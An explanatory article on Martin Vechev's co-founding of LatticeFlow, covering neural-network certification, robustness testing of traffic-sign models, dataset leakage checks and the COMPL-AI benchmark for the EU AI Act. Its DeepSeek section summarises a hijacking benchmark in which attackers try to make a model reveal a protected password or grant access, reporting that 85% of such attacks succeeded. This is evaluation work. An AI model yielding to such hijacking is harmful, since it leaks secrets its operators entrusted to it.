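# Martin Vechev as co-founder of LatticeFlow, a company for trustworthy AI

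## The founding of LatticeFlow and what its founders meant by trustworthy AI (2020–2021)

LatticeFlow, which now trades as LatticeFlow AI, is a Zurich company that sells software for checking AI models and their data. Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik, Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause, four computer scientists from ETH Zurich, founded it in mid-2020. Tsankov is chief executive and Bielik is chief technology officer, while Vechev and Krause stayed at the university as professors. When ETH Zurich (2021) announced the company's first funding, it described the two professors as researching the principles of trustworthy AI at the ETH AI Center, which Krause headed. Tsankov and Bielik explained the product in the announcement.

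In mid-2026, LatticeFlow AI's *About us* page listed both Vechev and Krause as "Co-founder and Scientific Advisor". A later version, from July 2026, keeps that title for Krause but lists Vechev only as "Co-founder", so that is his current title. Tsankov and Bielik sit on the board of directors, but Vechev does not.

Vechev's main post is at ETH, where he leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), according to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a biography from INSAIT, the Sofia research institute he also founded. LatticeFlow was his third start-up, after DeepCode, which used AI to find errors in programs, and ChainSecurity, a blockchain auditor he co-founded with Tsankov. In 2020 the security company Snyk bought DeepCode, and the professional-services firm PwC bought ChainSecurity.

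The founders started from a familiar problem in which a model does well on the images its developers set aside for testing but makes mistakes in use. ETH Zurich's example was a driver-assistance system that misreads a stop sign because the sun is shining into the camera or because the sign stands alongside other signs. A human driver would still stop in both cases. Such a system lacks robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

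In January 2021 LatticeFlow raised USD 2.8 million in a round led by the venture capital firms btov and Global Founders Capital. The company's press release, carried by the Swiss start-up news site Startupticker, calls the round a "Series B". This is almost certainly a mistake, because Vechev described the money to the Bulgarian news agency BTA as an initial investment, enough to develop the product for several years. He expected a larger Series A round afterwards to pay for selling it worldwide. The company's first users already included the Swiss railways, the US Army and the German information security office.

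In the same interview, *AI Startup Co-founded by Bulgarian Scientists Raises USD 2.8 Million*, he told Ilieva that trustworthy AI means that one can "mathematically ensure that an AI system does what we expect it to do". This is a much stronger requirement than good test results or even a long search that finds no errors, and it has a precise counterpart in his own laboratory's work.

### Certification and ERAN

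That counterpart is certification, a mathematical proof that a model's answer stays the same for every input in a stated range. In robustness testing, by contrast, an engineer tries many altered inputs and looks for failures. Testing can find errors, but it cannot prove that none exist, because there are too many inputs to try. A small black-and-white image of a handwritten numeral has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could take only two values, the number of possible images would have 237 digits. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), inferring robustness from a failed attack "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier", that is, with a claim about every input.

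A certificate covers an input x that the model classifies correctly and a range around it, usually every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The model's answer is certified if m stays above 0 everywhere in the range. Finding the exact minimum of m is very hard for a network with thousands of units, so Vechev's group used abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of computer programs. The analyst passes a description of the whole range through the network instead of a single image, and makes sure at each step that the description contains every value that could occur. If the lowest value of m in the final description is above 0, the proof is complete.

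In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr, Vechev and colleagues applied this in a system named DeepZ. The group later combined DeepZ with several successors in an open-source verifier called ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks). The company highlighted ERAN in its 2021 press release, saying it was the first system able to verify models with millions of parameters and had achieved the highest score at the first competition for certifying neural networks, in July 2020.

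### A proof with intervals

The simplest description of a range is an interval for each number. Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden unit, h = max(0, x1 − x2). This kind of unit, a ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let the correct class win whenever the margin

m = h − 0.5·x1 + 0.3

is above 0. At the input (0.5, 0.2), h is 0.3 and m is 0.35, so the model is right.

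If each input can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference is at least 0.1, and so is h. The term −0.5·x1 is at least −0.3. Adding the worst cases gives m ≥ 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.1. Since this is above 0, the answer is certified for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

With changes of up to 0.2, the same arithmetic cannot prove that m stays positive. Now x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0 to 0.4, so x1 − x2 can be negative and h can be 0. The term −0.5·x1 can fall to −0.35, so the lower bound on m is 0 − 0.35 + 0.3 = −0.05. But no input in this range fools the model, because the true minimum of m is 0.1, reached when both inputs equal 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. For h to be 0, x1 must be no larger than x2, and so at most 0.4, while −0.5·x1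 reaches −0.35 only if x1 is 0.7.

If the inputs may move by 0.5, a real error exists at (0.7, 0.7), where the margin is −0.05 and the wrong class scores higher.

| Largest change to each input | Lower bound on m from intervals | True minimum of m | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | The answer is proved stable |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.1 | Nothing is proved, though no error exists |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.05 | Nothing is proved; a search can find a real error |

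The intervals alone cannot separate the last two rows, so when a proof fails, ERAN searches for a concrete error. SRI Lab's *ERAN* page lists three possible verdicts: "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" and "Failed". "Failed" reflects a limit of the analysis and is not evidence of a fault in the model. In the toy example, intervals certify the answer only for changes below 0.14, although the model's answer stays the same for any change below 0.4.

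### Why size is the difficulty

In a real network, the intervals computed for one layer become the input to the next, so the excess width compounds. If each of ten layers made the interval twice as wide as necessary, the final interval would be about a thousand times too wide, and a lower bound taken from it would be useless.

Researchers have two main remedies. One is to keep track of how the quantities depend on each other. DeepPoly, the method that Vechev's group introduced in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), does this by combining intervals with polyhedra, which are sets of linear inequalities. In the toy model, h is never smaller than x1 − x2. Replacing h with this lower bound gives m ≥ 0.5·x1 − x2 + 0.3. For changes of up to 0.2, the right-hand side is at least 0.05, so the proof that failed with intervals now succeeds.

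The other remedy is to split the range into pieces. Plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.05 both for x1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and for x1 between 0.5 and 0.7, so both halves are certified, and therefore the whole range is too. Splitting takes more time, because each further round can double the number of pieces. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that for some families of networks, any complete verifier, meaning one that always gives a definite answer, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

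Verification can leave many cases unsettled, as the SRI Lab's own figures show. In one test, a small network trained in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits classified 960 of 1,000 images correctly. The test allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. ERAN's most precise method proved that 510 of the 960 classifications were stable under such changes, and at most 842 could be. For the other 332 images, about a third of those classified correctly, the test neither proved stability nor found an error.

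Training a network with the proof in mind narrows this gap, but sometimes makes the network much less accurate. On small colour photographs, ERAN certified 249 of a possible 253 images for one such network, but the network had classified only 289 of the 1,000 test images correctly. The share of images certified also depends on the size of the permitted change. For a larger digit-reading network, also trained to be provable, the share that DeepPoly certified fell from 97% at a change of 0.1 to 43% at 0.3.

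Certification has since scaled to larger networks, but not to the largest models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification "an open problem". Most of the networks in their competition have between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest has 138 million, though the entrants who attempted it did not necessarily prove every property of it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by building every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Their proofs cover only small changes to the input, and the technique does not directly help a company that has already trained an ordinary model.

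ERAN is not among the tools ranked in the 2025 or 2026 competitions, but its approach survives in them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the best tools were converging on linear bounds, a close relative of DeepPoly, combined with systematic splitting of the range. The competition's scoring also keeps the distinction made in the toy example. A tool earns ten points for either a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

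### From the definition to the product

Unlimited computing time would not have solved the founders' stop-sign problem, because a verifier's certificate covers only changes that someone has specified as a mathematical range. ERAN can handle changes in pixel values, geometric transformations of an image, and deformations that shift pixels around. Glare on a lens, or a second sign on the same pole, is much harder to specify this way. One benchmark in the 2025 competition approaches the problem by using a second neural network to generate the altered images, in this case sheared versions of handwritten digits. The proof then holds for the alterations that the second network can produce, but it does not show whether those match what a camera encounters on the road. Vechev's phrase "what we expect it to do" covers far more than stability under a listed set of changes.

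In January 2021 the company offered customers something more modest than his definition, but probably more useful to them. Bielik told ETH Zurich that the first step towards reliable models was "the ability to comprehensively assess" them during development and deployment. According to the press release, companies could use the product to assess and improve their models and datasets, identify critical failure modes and safeguard models already in use. Neither announcement included a promise of a certificate for customers' own models. ERAN appears in both as proof of the founders' expertise, and Krause hoped that the spin-off would help bring ETH's technology into industry.

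## Testing image-recognition models and their data for public bodies and industry (2020–2023)

The early LatticeFlow project with the fullest public record is a study of traffic-sign recognition for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). According to the BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the office used this case in 2020 to investigate for the first time how far one can test the reliability of AI systems under different environmental conditions. LatticeFlow's four founders, including Vechev, wrote the technical report. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) then summarised the work for a wider audience. Three BSI researchers wrote this summary with Bielik and Tsankov; Vechev was not an author.

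They tested their models instead of certifying them, because certification did not scale to the vision models companies used and covered few kinds of change. Even a simple rotation was hard to verify. Two of the four verification papers they cited on this point came from Vechev's laboratory. They also warned that a proof about pixel changes could create a false sense of security about other changes to a road sign. Testing works on any model and with any change an engineer can program.

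### How the traffic-sign study worked

The authors trained two networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs in 43 classes, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. The larger network used the standard Inception-v3 design and was trained on ImageNet before the traffic signs. It took images of 299 by 299 pixels and classified 99.0% of the test images correctly. The smaller network was trained only on the traffic signs, took images of 32 by 32 pixels and reached 97.4%. On the full test set, that is about 130 errors for the larger network and 330 for the smaller one.

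The authors then altered the test images in four general ways:

- **Noise:** random disturbances of the kind that a poor sensor produces.
- **Pixel changes:** either a few pixels changed by any amount, or all pixels changed by a little.
- **Geometry:** rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, blurring and similar distortions.
- **Colour:** brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and colour depth.

They added two changes designed for road signs. One places a sticker of varying size, position and angle on the sign. The other, which they called adaptive brightness, lightens some parts of the image and darkens others, as happens when surfaces reflect light differently.

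Each change has a limit, such as a rotation of at most 15 degrees. The robustness score for a change is the share of correctly classified images that the model still labels correctly in every tested version within the limit. In the paper's example, a score of 86.5% for rotation means that the model mislabeled 13.5% of these images at one or more tested angles within 15 degrees.

This measure is strict, because a single bad angle makes an image count as a failure. But a search may miss the bad angle, so a robustness score is an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust. The share that a verifier certifies is a lower limit.

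### What the tests found

Both networks coped well with random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness or hue, scoring at least 93.9%. The authors had trained both on images that were randomly cropped, recoloured and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and they noted that robustness partly depended on what the networks had seen in training. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the networks would handle unfamiliar changes.

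Both networks had much more trouble with the road-sign changes. They became far less robust when brightness varied across the image, and the authors described the networks' robustness to stickers as "very low indeed". Stickers are common on city signs, so this weakness matters for ordinary driving even without a deliberate attack.

Among the general tests, small changes to all pixels at once did the most damage. The smaller network was robust on about half the images and the larger one on almost none, although the larger one was more accurate. The paper attributes the differences between the networks partly to their structure and image resolution. The larger network takes in about 87 times as many numbers per image, which may give tiny changes more room to add up. Carefully chosen pixel patterns seldom arise by chance on a road, so this result is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to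 bad weather.

Real conditions also come in combinations. In one test, the score was 94.7% with shifting the image allowed, 93.0% with scaling allowed, and 85.5% with both allowed. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the expected score for both would be 0.947 × 0.930, or 88.1%.

The network failed on 5.3% of images when they were only shifted and on 7.0% when they were only scaled. Even if these were entirely different images, they would add up to only 12.3%, but the combined test found failures on 14.5%. So the network failed on at least 2.2% of the images, about one in 45, only when they were both shifted and scaled, and testing one change at a time cannot find these cases.

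Berghoff and colleagues also looked for common features among the failures. For the smaller network, they found recognisable groups, such as signs in direct sunlight and signs in very dark images. The sunlight group resembles the founders' original example of a stop sign that a car misreads because of the sun. A developer could respond to such a finding by photographing more signs in sunlight. The researchers thought improving the training data in this way was promising, but left it for later work.

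They acknowledged that they had trained both networks with very limited resources, and they expected carmakers' models to be more robust on average. They also acknowledged testing few targeted attacks, which would probably lower the scores further. The figures describe two experimental networks and do not measure the safety of any car on the road. The procedure was the more lasting contribution, and the authors wanted regulators to go further by setting standard test criteria and making compliance compulsory.

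In 2022 the BSI continued this work with a project to develop general requirements, test methods and tools for auditing AI in vehicles, as a first step towards a technical guideline. Berghoff and von Twickel of the BSI, who co-wrote the traffic-sign study, also worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik on a paper about such audits, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues). LatticeFlow was not among the organisations behind that paper. Traffic-sign recognition has improved, but Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* that neural networks still misclassified a small number of signs.

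### Looking for faults in the data

Many of a model's weaknesses come from its data. A network learns from the labels on its training images, and developers judge it by its score on other labelled images. Wrong labels weaken the model and make its score unreliable, and test images that resemble the training images too closely also make the score unreliable. LatticeFlow's product therefore examined datasets as well as models. Two articles on the company's website, probably from 2024, explain the methods in some detail.

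One of them concerns RailSem19, a public dataset from the Austrian Institute of Technology. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues presented it in *RailSem19* as the first public dataset for teaching computers to understand scenes from trains and trams. It contains 8,500 annotated scenes filmed from the front of a rail vehicle, including more than 1,000 with railway crossings and 1,200 from trams. The annotators marked which pixels belong to rails, cars, people and other things.

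In *Finding and Managing Anomalies*, Yonchev looked for images and objects in this dataset that differ from the rest. Software can do this by giving each sample an anomaly score. One common algorithm, isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any sample that is alone after only a few splits. A person then looks at the highest-scoring samples.

Some of the unusual images were good data, showing dark tunnels, rain on the lens or pedestrians crossing the track. A developer should keep these and probably collect more, because a mistake in such a scene could cause an accident. Other anomalies were faults. Yonchev found tracks that the annotators had marked only in part, single rails labelled as whole tracks, and labels covering just one pixel. Engineers can therefore use anomaly scores to find samples to check, but a person still has to decide whether to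 correct each sample, remove it or find more like it.

He then tried to collect every image in which a windscreen wiper blocks the view. The usual approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists. This worked poorly because the embeddings of the wiper images were scattered among the others. Searching for the nearest neighbours of a few examples has the same weakness because it uses the same embeddings. LatticeFlow's alternative, which it calls "concepts", uses the examples to learn a new representation in which the wiper images lie close together.

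Yonchev presents the resulting set as complete, but does not say how many images were found or missed. He also does not count the wrong labels or train a model on corrected data. The case shows convincingly that a respected public dataset contains several kinds of error, but not how common they are or how much fixing them would improve a model.

### Leakage between training and test data

Another fault, data leakage, makes a model look better than it is. It occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data, so that the test partly measures memorization. Merkli's *Engineer's Guide to Automatically Identifying and Mitigating Data Leakage* gives an example close to one of LatticeFlow's own projects, in which a train with a camera photographs the same stretch of rail on several journeys. If a developer divides the photographs at random into training and test sets, the model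 may be trained on a piece of rail photographed on Monday and tested on the same piece photographed on Tuesday. Developers can prevent this by putting all photographs of the same location in the same set.

Medical data pose the same problem. Merkli cites a well-known set of 112,120 chest X-rays, in which only 17,503 come from patients with a single scan. In the original version of one study, researchers split the scans into training and test sets without regard to the patient, an error they later corrected. Suppose a patient has five scans and each has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one of them lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The model can then do well on the test by recognising the patient's body instead of the disease.

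Merkli describes four automated checks:

| Check | What the software looks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The same or nearly the same sample in both sets | Choosing a measure of likeness that works on large datasets |
| Group | One person or place in both sets | Missing or wrong information about who or where |
| Time | Later data in training, earlier data in testing | Missing or unreliable dates |
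| Target | A clue that gives away the answer | Telling a false clue from a legitimate one |

The target check needs the most human judgement. In one COVID-19 dataset, most of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19 had an "R" printed in one corner, and a model learned to use the letter. Software can show that the model relies on that corner, but someone who knows X-rays has to recognise that the letter is irrelevant.

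Merkli also cites a study of eye and tissue scans in which leakage inflated accuracy by 5% to 30%. Figures like these, all from outside researchers, show that the problem is serious but do not measure how much leakage LatticeFlow's software finds.

### Blind spots and the US Army

Even when the data is clean, a model can have a blind spot, a recognisable group of inputs on which it does much worse than its average. Suppose a detector finds 98% of aircraft over open country but only 75% over cities. If 95 of every 100 aircraft in the test are over open country, it still finds almost 97% overall. To find the blind spot, an engineer has to divide the images by some property, such as lighting or background, and compare the results.

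In August 2023 LatticeFlow (2023) announced that, as part of its work with the US Army, it had examined a state-of-the-art model for detecting aircraft. The direction an aircraft pointed did not affect the model, but changes in lighting made it unstable, and its performance fell to 75% over urban areas.

The announcement's text omits the model's average score and the number of urban images, both of which are needed to interpret the 75% figure. If the urban group had 20 aircraft, 75% would mean 15 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. With 2,000 aircraft, the range would be roughly 73% to 77%. A tool that compares many groups will also find some that look bad by chance, so a developer should confirm a blind spot on new images before paying to fix it.

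The company's relationship with the Army publicly began with a competition. In *Joint services announce winners of global AI competition*, Sarantinos (2021) reported for the Army that judges chose ten finalists from 26 proposals from eight countries. MarshallAI came first and won USD 70,000, and LatticeFlow came second and won USD 50,000. Each finalist also received USD 10,000. LatticeFlow (2021) wrote on its website that it had been "selected as a winner", which fits the Army's list of three winning companies but leaves out the ranking.

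The size of any later contract is unclear. Sarantinos mentioned follow-on contracts only as an opportunity for the finalists, and LatticeFlow's 2023 announcement includes no contract or sum. The company called the relationship a "three-year long strategic engagement", but Startupticker's *US Army and LatticeFlow reveal results of their strategic collaboration* dates its start to 2021, so by August 2023 it had lasted less than three years.

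The collaboration produced a conference paper, *Toward Mission-Critical AI* (Linkov, Stoddard and colleagues, 2023). Igor Linkov, who worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers, presented it in Tallinn at the annual conference of NATO's cyber defence centre. His eight co-authors included Bielik and Tsankov but not Vechev. Jančárková, Giovannelli and colleagues (2023), who edited the proceedings, described the paper as offering "a concept" of interpretable, actionable and resilient AI. Reviewers assessed all the conference papers without knowing who had written them.

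LatticeFlow claimed, based on this work, that a whole system "could undergo a dramatic degradation by 150x" when conditions change, even though its individual models might lose only a little performance. Its example was a vehicle in which several AI models process the sensor data and pass their results to a controller that steers. The company did not explain in the announcement what quantity became 150 times worse, or from what starting point.

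Small losses can combine into a large one. Suppose a vehicle has three independent detectors and misses an obstacle only if all three miss it. If each misses 1% of obstacles, all three miss one in a million. If bad weather raises each detector's rate to 5.3%, the joint rate rises about 150-fold, but the vehicle still misses only 15 obstacles in 100,000. A rise in failed missions from 0.5% to 75% would also be 150-fold, and would make the vehicle useless. The announcement therefore supports the general advice to test whole systems as well as their parts, but a commander cannot tell from its number alone how often the vehicle would fail.

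### Railways, investors and the customer list

The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), one of LatticeFlow's first users, planned to photograph its rails from a train and use AI models to look for defects in the pictures. Inspecting rails by hand takes many workers and puts them in dangerous places. In an undated announcement, LatticeFlow described a partnership with SBB, Siemens and ETH to test whether the models would still work with scratches on the lens, raindrops or snow on the rails.

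The partners planned to assess SBB's models on LatticeFlow's platform and improve them if necessary. Meanwhile, they would study how existing railway safety standards apply to AI. The announcement names two SBB managers, Ilir Fetai and Andre Roger. It contains plans but no results, so it doesn't show whether the models became reliable enough to replace human inspectors.

After the company's first round, Vechev expected it to raise a larger sum next. It did so in 2022, raising USD 12 million from Atlantic Bridge, OpenOcean and FPV Ventures, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*. The company also announced an office in Sofia next to INSAIT. Vechev, who had founded both organisations, spoke as INSAIT's architect and called the office "a key step towards positioning Bulgaria as a high-tech destination", while Tsankov spoke for the company about its prospects.

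The same INSAIT article names the US Army, the BSI and Siemens as users of the product, alongside the younger companies Intenseye, Voxel AI and Carscan. For the BSI, the method and scores are public. For the Army, there is a prize, a joint paper and two headline figures, and for Siemens there is the railway partnership. The article does not describe how Intenseye, Voxel AI or Carscan used the software, so naming them is evidence that LatticeFlow made sales, but not that the software improved their models.

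In early 2023, LatticeFlow began offering a service alongside its software for clients that wanted an outside opinion. It would assess their data and models against ISO standards for data quality and robustness.

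## COMPL-AI and the testing of language models against the EU AI Act (2024–2025)

By 2023 LatticeFlow was assessing clients' models against voluntary ISO standards. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament passed on 13 March 2024 and which came into force that August, is binding. It also covers large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In October 2024 ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow published COMPL-AI, a technical interpretation of the Act with a set of tests for these models.

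### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, for example in education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, are legal but carry strict duties. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose AI models to document the models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The most capable of these models count as having "systemic risk". *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) lists the further duties for such models as thorough evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and strong cybersecurity.

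One product can fall under several categories. A language model is a general-purpose model, but a company that builds an exam-marking system for schools on top of it may be selling a high-risk system, in which case both sets of duties apply.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but doesn't define a unit or a pass mark, so engineers have little to measure. Laws often leave such gaps on purpose so that judges can use discretion and technical standards can supply the detail, but those standards did not yet exist in 2024.

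### From the law to a number

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, proposed a way to fill the gap. The paper's twelve authors include Vechev, listed under ETH and INSAIT, and Tsankov and Bielik, both listed under LatticeFlow.

COMPL-AI starts from six ethical principles in Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. It translates duties in the Act's articles into 18 technical requirements and places each under a principle. It uses existing or new benchmarks to test 12 of the requirements. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A requirement's score is the simple average of its benchmarks, a principle's score is the average of its requirements, and the overall score is the average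 of the principles. The overall score covers only five principles because COMPL-AI identifies no technical requirement for the model itself under human oversight.

The principles carry less legal weight than this structure suggests. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA* that Recital 27 only recalls seven non-binding principles from an earlier expert group. COMPL-AI leaves out the seventh, accountability, because the Act mentions it without defining it.

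For example, Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. COMPL-AI turns these passages into a technical requirement called "robustness and predictability" and uses five benchmarks to test it. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the best model overall in the 2024 evaluation, and Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral.

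| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered exam questions | Answer 500 multiple-choice questions despite typos, synonyms, dialect and other harmless changes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reversed questions | Notice that a small change to a yes-or-no question reverses the answer | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Reversed reviews | Notice that a small change to a film review reverses its verdict | 0.99 | 0.12 |
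| Forecasts | Predict, for five future dates, a number that cannot fall, such as a world record | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Self-consistency | Describe a topic without contradicting itself | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The score for the altered exam questions is the model's accuracy on the altered versions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. A model that gets 60% of the originals right and 57% of the altered questions right scores 0.95. This is much less strict than the robustness score in the traffic-sign study, where a single bad version made an image count as a failure. Because COMPL-AI compares only averages, a model can still score 1 if the alterations make some of its right answers wrong and as many of its wrong answers right. A model that guessed at random would also score about 1, since typos do not make guesses worse. All eleven models that took this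 test scored at least 0.94, so the score barely distinguishes them.

The reversed questions and reviews distinguish between the models far better. In both tests, the model sees the original with its correct answer, and then the altered version. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and Mistral-7B scored much lower. It probably tended to repeat the answer it had just seen, which is always wrong for the altered version.

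The forecasting score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the dates. If the predictions always rise, ρ is 1. If they have no relation to the dates, ρ is 0 and the score is 0.5. Mistral-7B's score of 0.58 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.16. On the reversed questions, a score of 0.5 means instead that half the answers were right. An average over such different scales can rank models roughly, but an average of 0.53 can't be read as a proportion.

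### Requirements without a test

Six of the 18 requirements have no benchmark. Three require documents, such as a general description of the model. For a fourth, environmental impact, the suite has a form on which the developer reports the energy used in training. The other two, explainability and corrigibility, had no usable test.

The COMPL-AI paper reports no rigorous way to measure how well anyone can explain a language model's output. One can ask the model to explain itself, but earlier research had shown that such explanations are often unreliable. Corrigibility had no agreed technical definition, and it depends heavily on the system around the model. Its legal basis is also weak. The paper derives it from Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether to classify more systems as high-risk. One factor is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", which concerns undoing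 a decision and has little to do with the model that helped to make it.

The Act requires that people who use a high-risk system can interpret its output. COMPL-AI scores interpretability through a narrow substitute, calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. Calibration helps a user decide how far to trust an answer, but the COMPL-AI paper acknowledges that it leaves out other parts of the requirement.

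### The 2024 evaluation

Guldimann and colleagues tested twelve models, nine open and three closed. All are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show how the method works in practice.

| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.61 |
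| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Overall** | **0.84** | **0.72** |
| Overall without privacy | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Mistral-7B did badly on robustness and safety, and its overall score of 0.72 looks respectable partly because of the privacy principle. To test user privacy, the researchers gave each model the names of people from a public text collection and checked whether it completed their email addresses. Without the models' training data, they could not look for the personal details that a model was most likely to have memorised. Every model scored 1. The copyright test, which used passages from well-known books, had the same weakness, and no model scored below 0.98. The researchers concluded that these tests were largely ineffective. Leaving the principle out lowers both overall scores and widens the gap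 between the two models from 0.12 to 0.14.

On traceability, by contrast, all twelve models scored 0. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that a machine can detect it, and the suite tests for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which no model offered. Without the zero for traceability, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score would have been 0.95 instead of 0.71.

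Missing tests also affected the ranking. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came second with 0.82. The interpretability tests could not be run on it, so the zero for traceability made up a third of the weight in its transparency score, compared with a quarter in GPT-4 Turbo's. If Claude had matched GPT-4 Turbo on interpretability, the two would have tied overall at 0.84. GPT-4 Turbo also led on robustness and predictability by 0.90 to 0.81, but only two of the five tests were run on Claude, and the models scored almost the same on those.

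The differences between the largest and smallest models are more convincing. The three models with the lowest robustness and predictability scores all had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Models that did well on exams did not always do well elsewhere. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.71 for capabilities, the second-highest among the open models, but came last for fairness. Yi-34B denied being human in only 36% of its answers to the 74 questions about it.

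### How the partners presented the results

LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced the release on 16 October 2024. Vechev, speaking as an ETH professor and head of INSAIT, called COMPL-AI an "evolving project" and asked other researchers and practitioners to improve it by "refining the AI Act mapping" and adding more benchmarks. He also thought the method could work for future laws outside the EU. Tsankov, speaking for the company, was more ambitious and wanted organisations to have AI systems "fully aligned with the regulatory requirements".

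The announcement also quoted Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". The Commission helps enforce the Act, but Regnier did not endorse the scores or adopt the tests.

According to the announcement, the suite had 27 benchmarks, and the paper's appendix also describes 27, but the paper reports running "up to 23". Two of the 27 examine training data, which the authors did not have, and one examines a watermark, which no model offered. That leaves 24, which is also the number of benchmarks with scores in the paper's tables, so the 23 seems to be a miscount.

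LatticeFlow AI also said that many models scored "only around 50%" on cybersecurity and fairness. GPT-4 Turbo's fairness score of 0.50 is the average of 0.88 and 0.13 on two very different tests, so it does not mean that half of the model's decisions discriminate against someone. In one test, the model predicts people's incomes and loses points if its predictions differ between men and women. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would score a perfect 1. In the other, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, then does so again after learning, say, the user's religion. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two. If 10 films match, the score is 10 divided by 30, or 0.33. Only the worst-scoring group for each characteristic counts.

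### The DeepSeek test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Within weeks LatticeFlow had run COMPL-AI on two smaller models related to R1 and published the findings as *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025). INSAIT described the study as joint work, while LatticeFlow said it had performed the evaluation itself, and neither account quotes Vechev.

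DeepSeek had made both models by distillation, training two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate a large one. LatticeFlow compared each distilled model with its base model and with the other models on the COMPL-AI leaderboard. The comparison with the base model is more informative because the two have the same size and design and differ mainly in DeepSeek's extra training.

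The clearest result was in cybersecurity, where both distilled models ranked last and were easier to hijack than their base models. In the benchmark for hijacking and leakage, the model must protect a secret password while attackers try to make it grant access or reveal the password. The score is the share of attacks that fail. The distilled Llama model scored 0.15, according to ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?*, so 85% of the attacks succeeded. Llama 2 70B had scored 0.43 and Claude 3 Opus 0.84.

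LatticeFlow's announcement gives only rankings for bias and toxicity, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were. The distilled models were below average on bias and "significantly" more biased than their base models, but produced less toxic text. Tsankov also named censorship as a critical gap, although none of the listed findings concerns it. Some results were good. ITPro reported that the models consistently denied being human and that the Qwen version scored 0.71 for coding, more than twice Llama 2 70B's 0.31.

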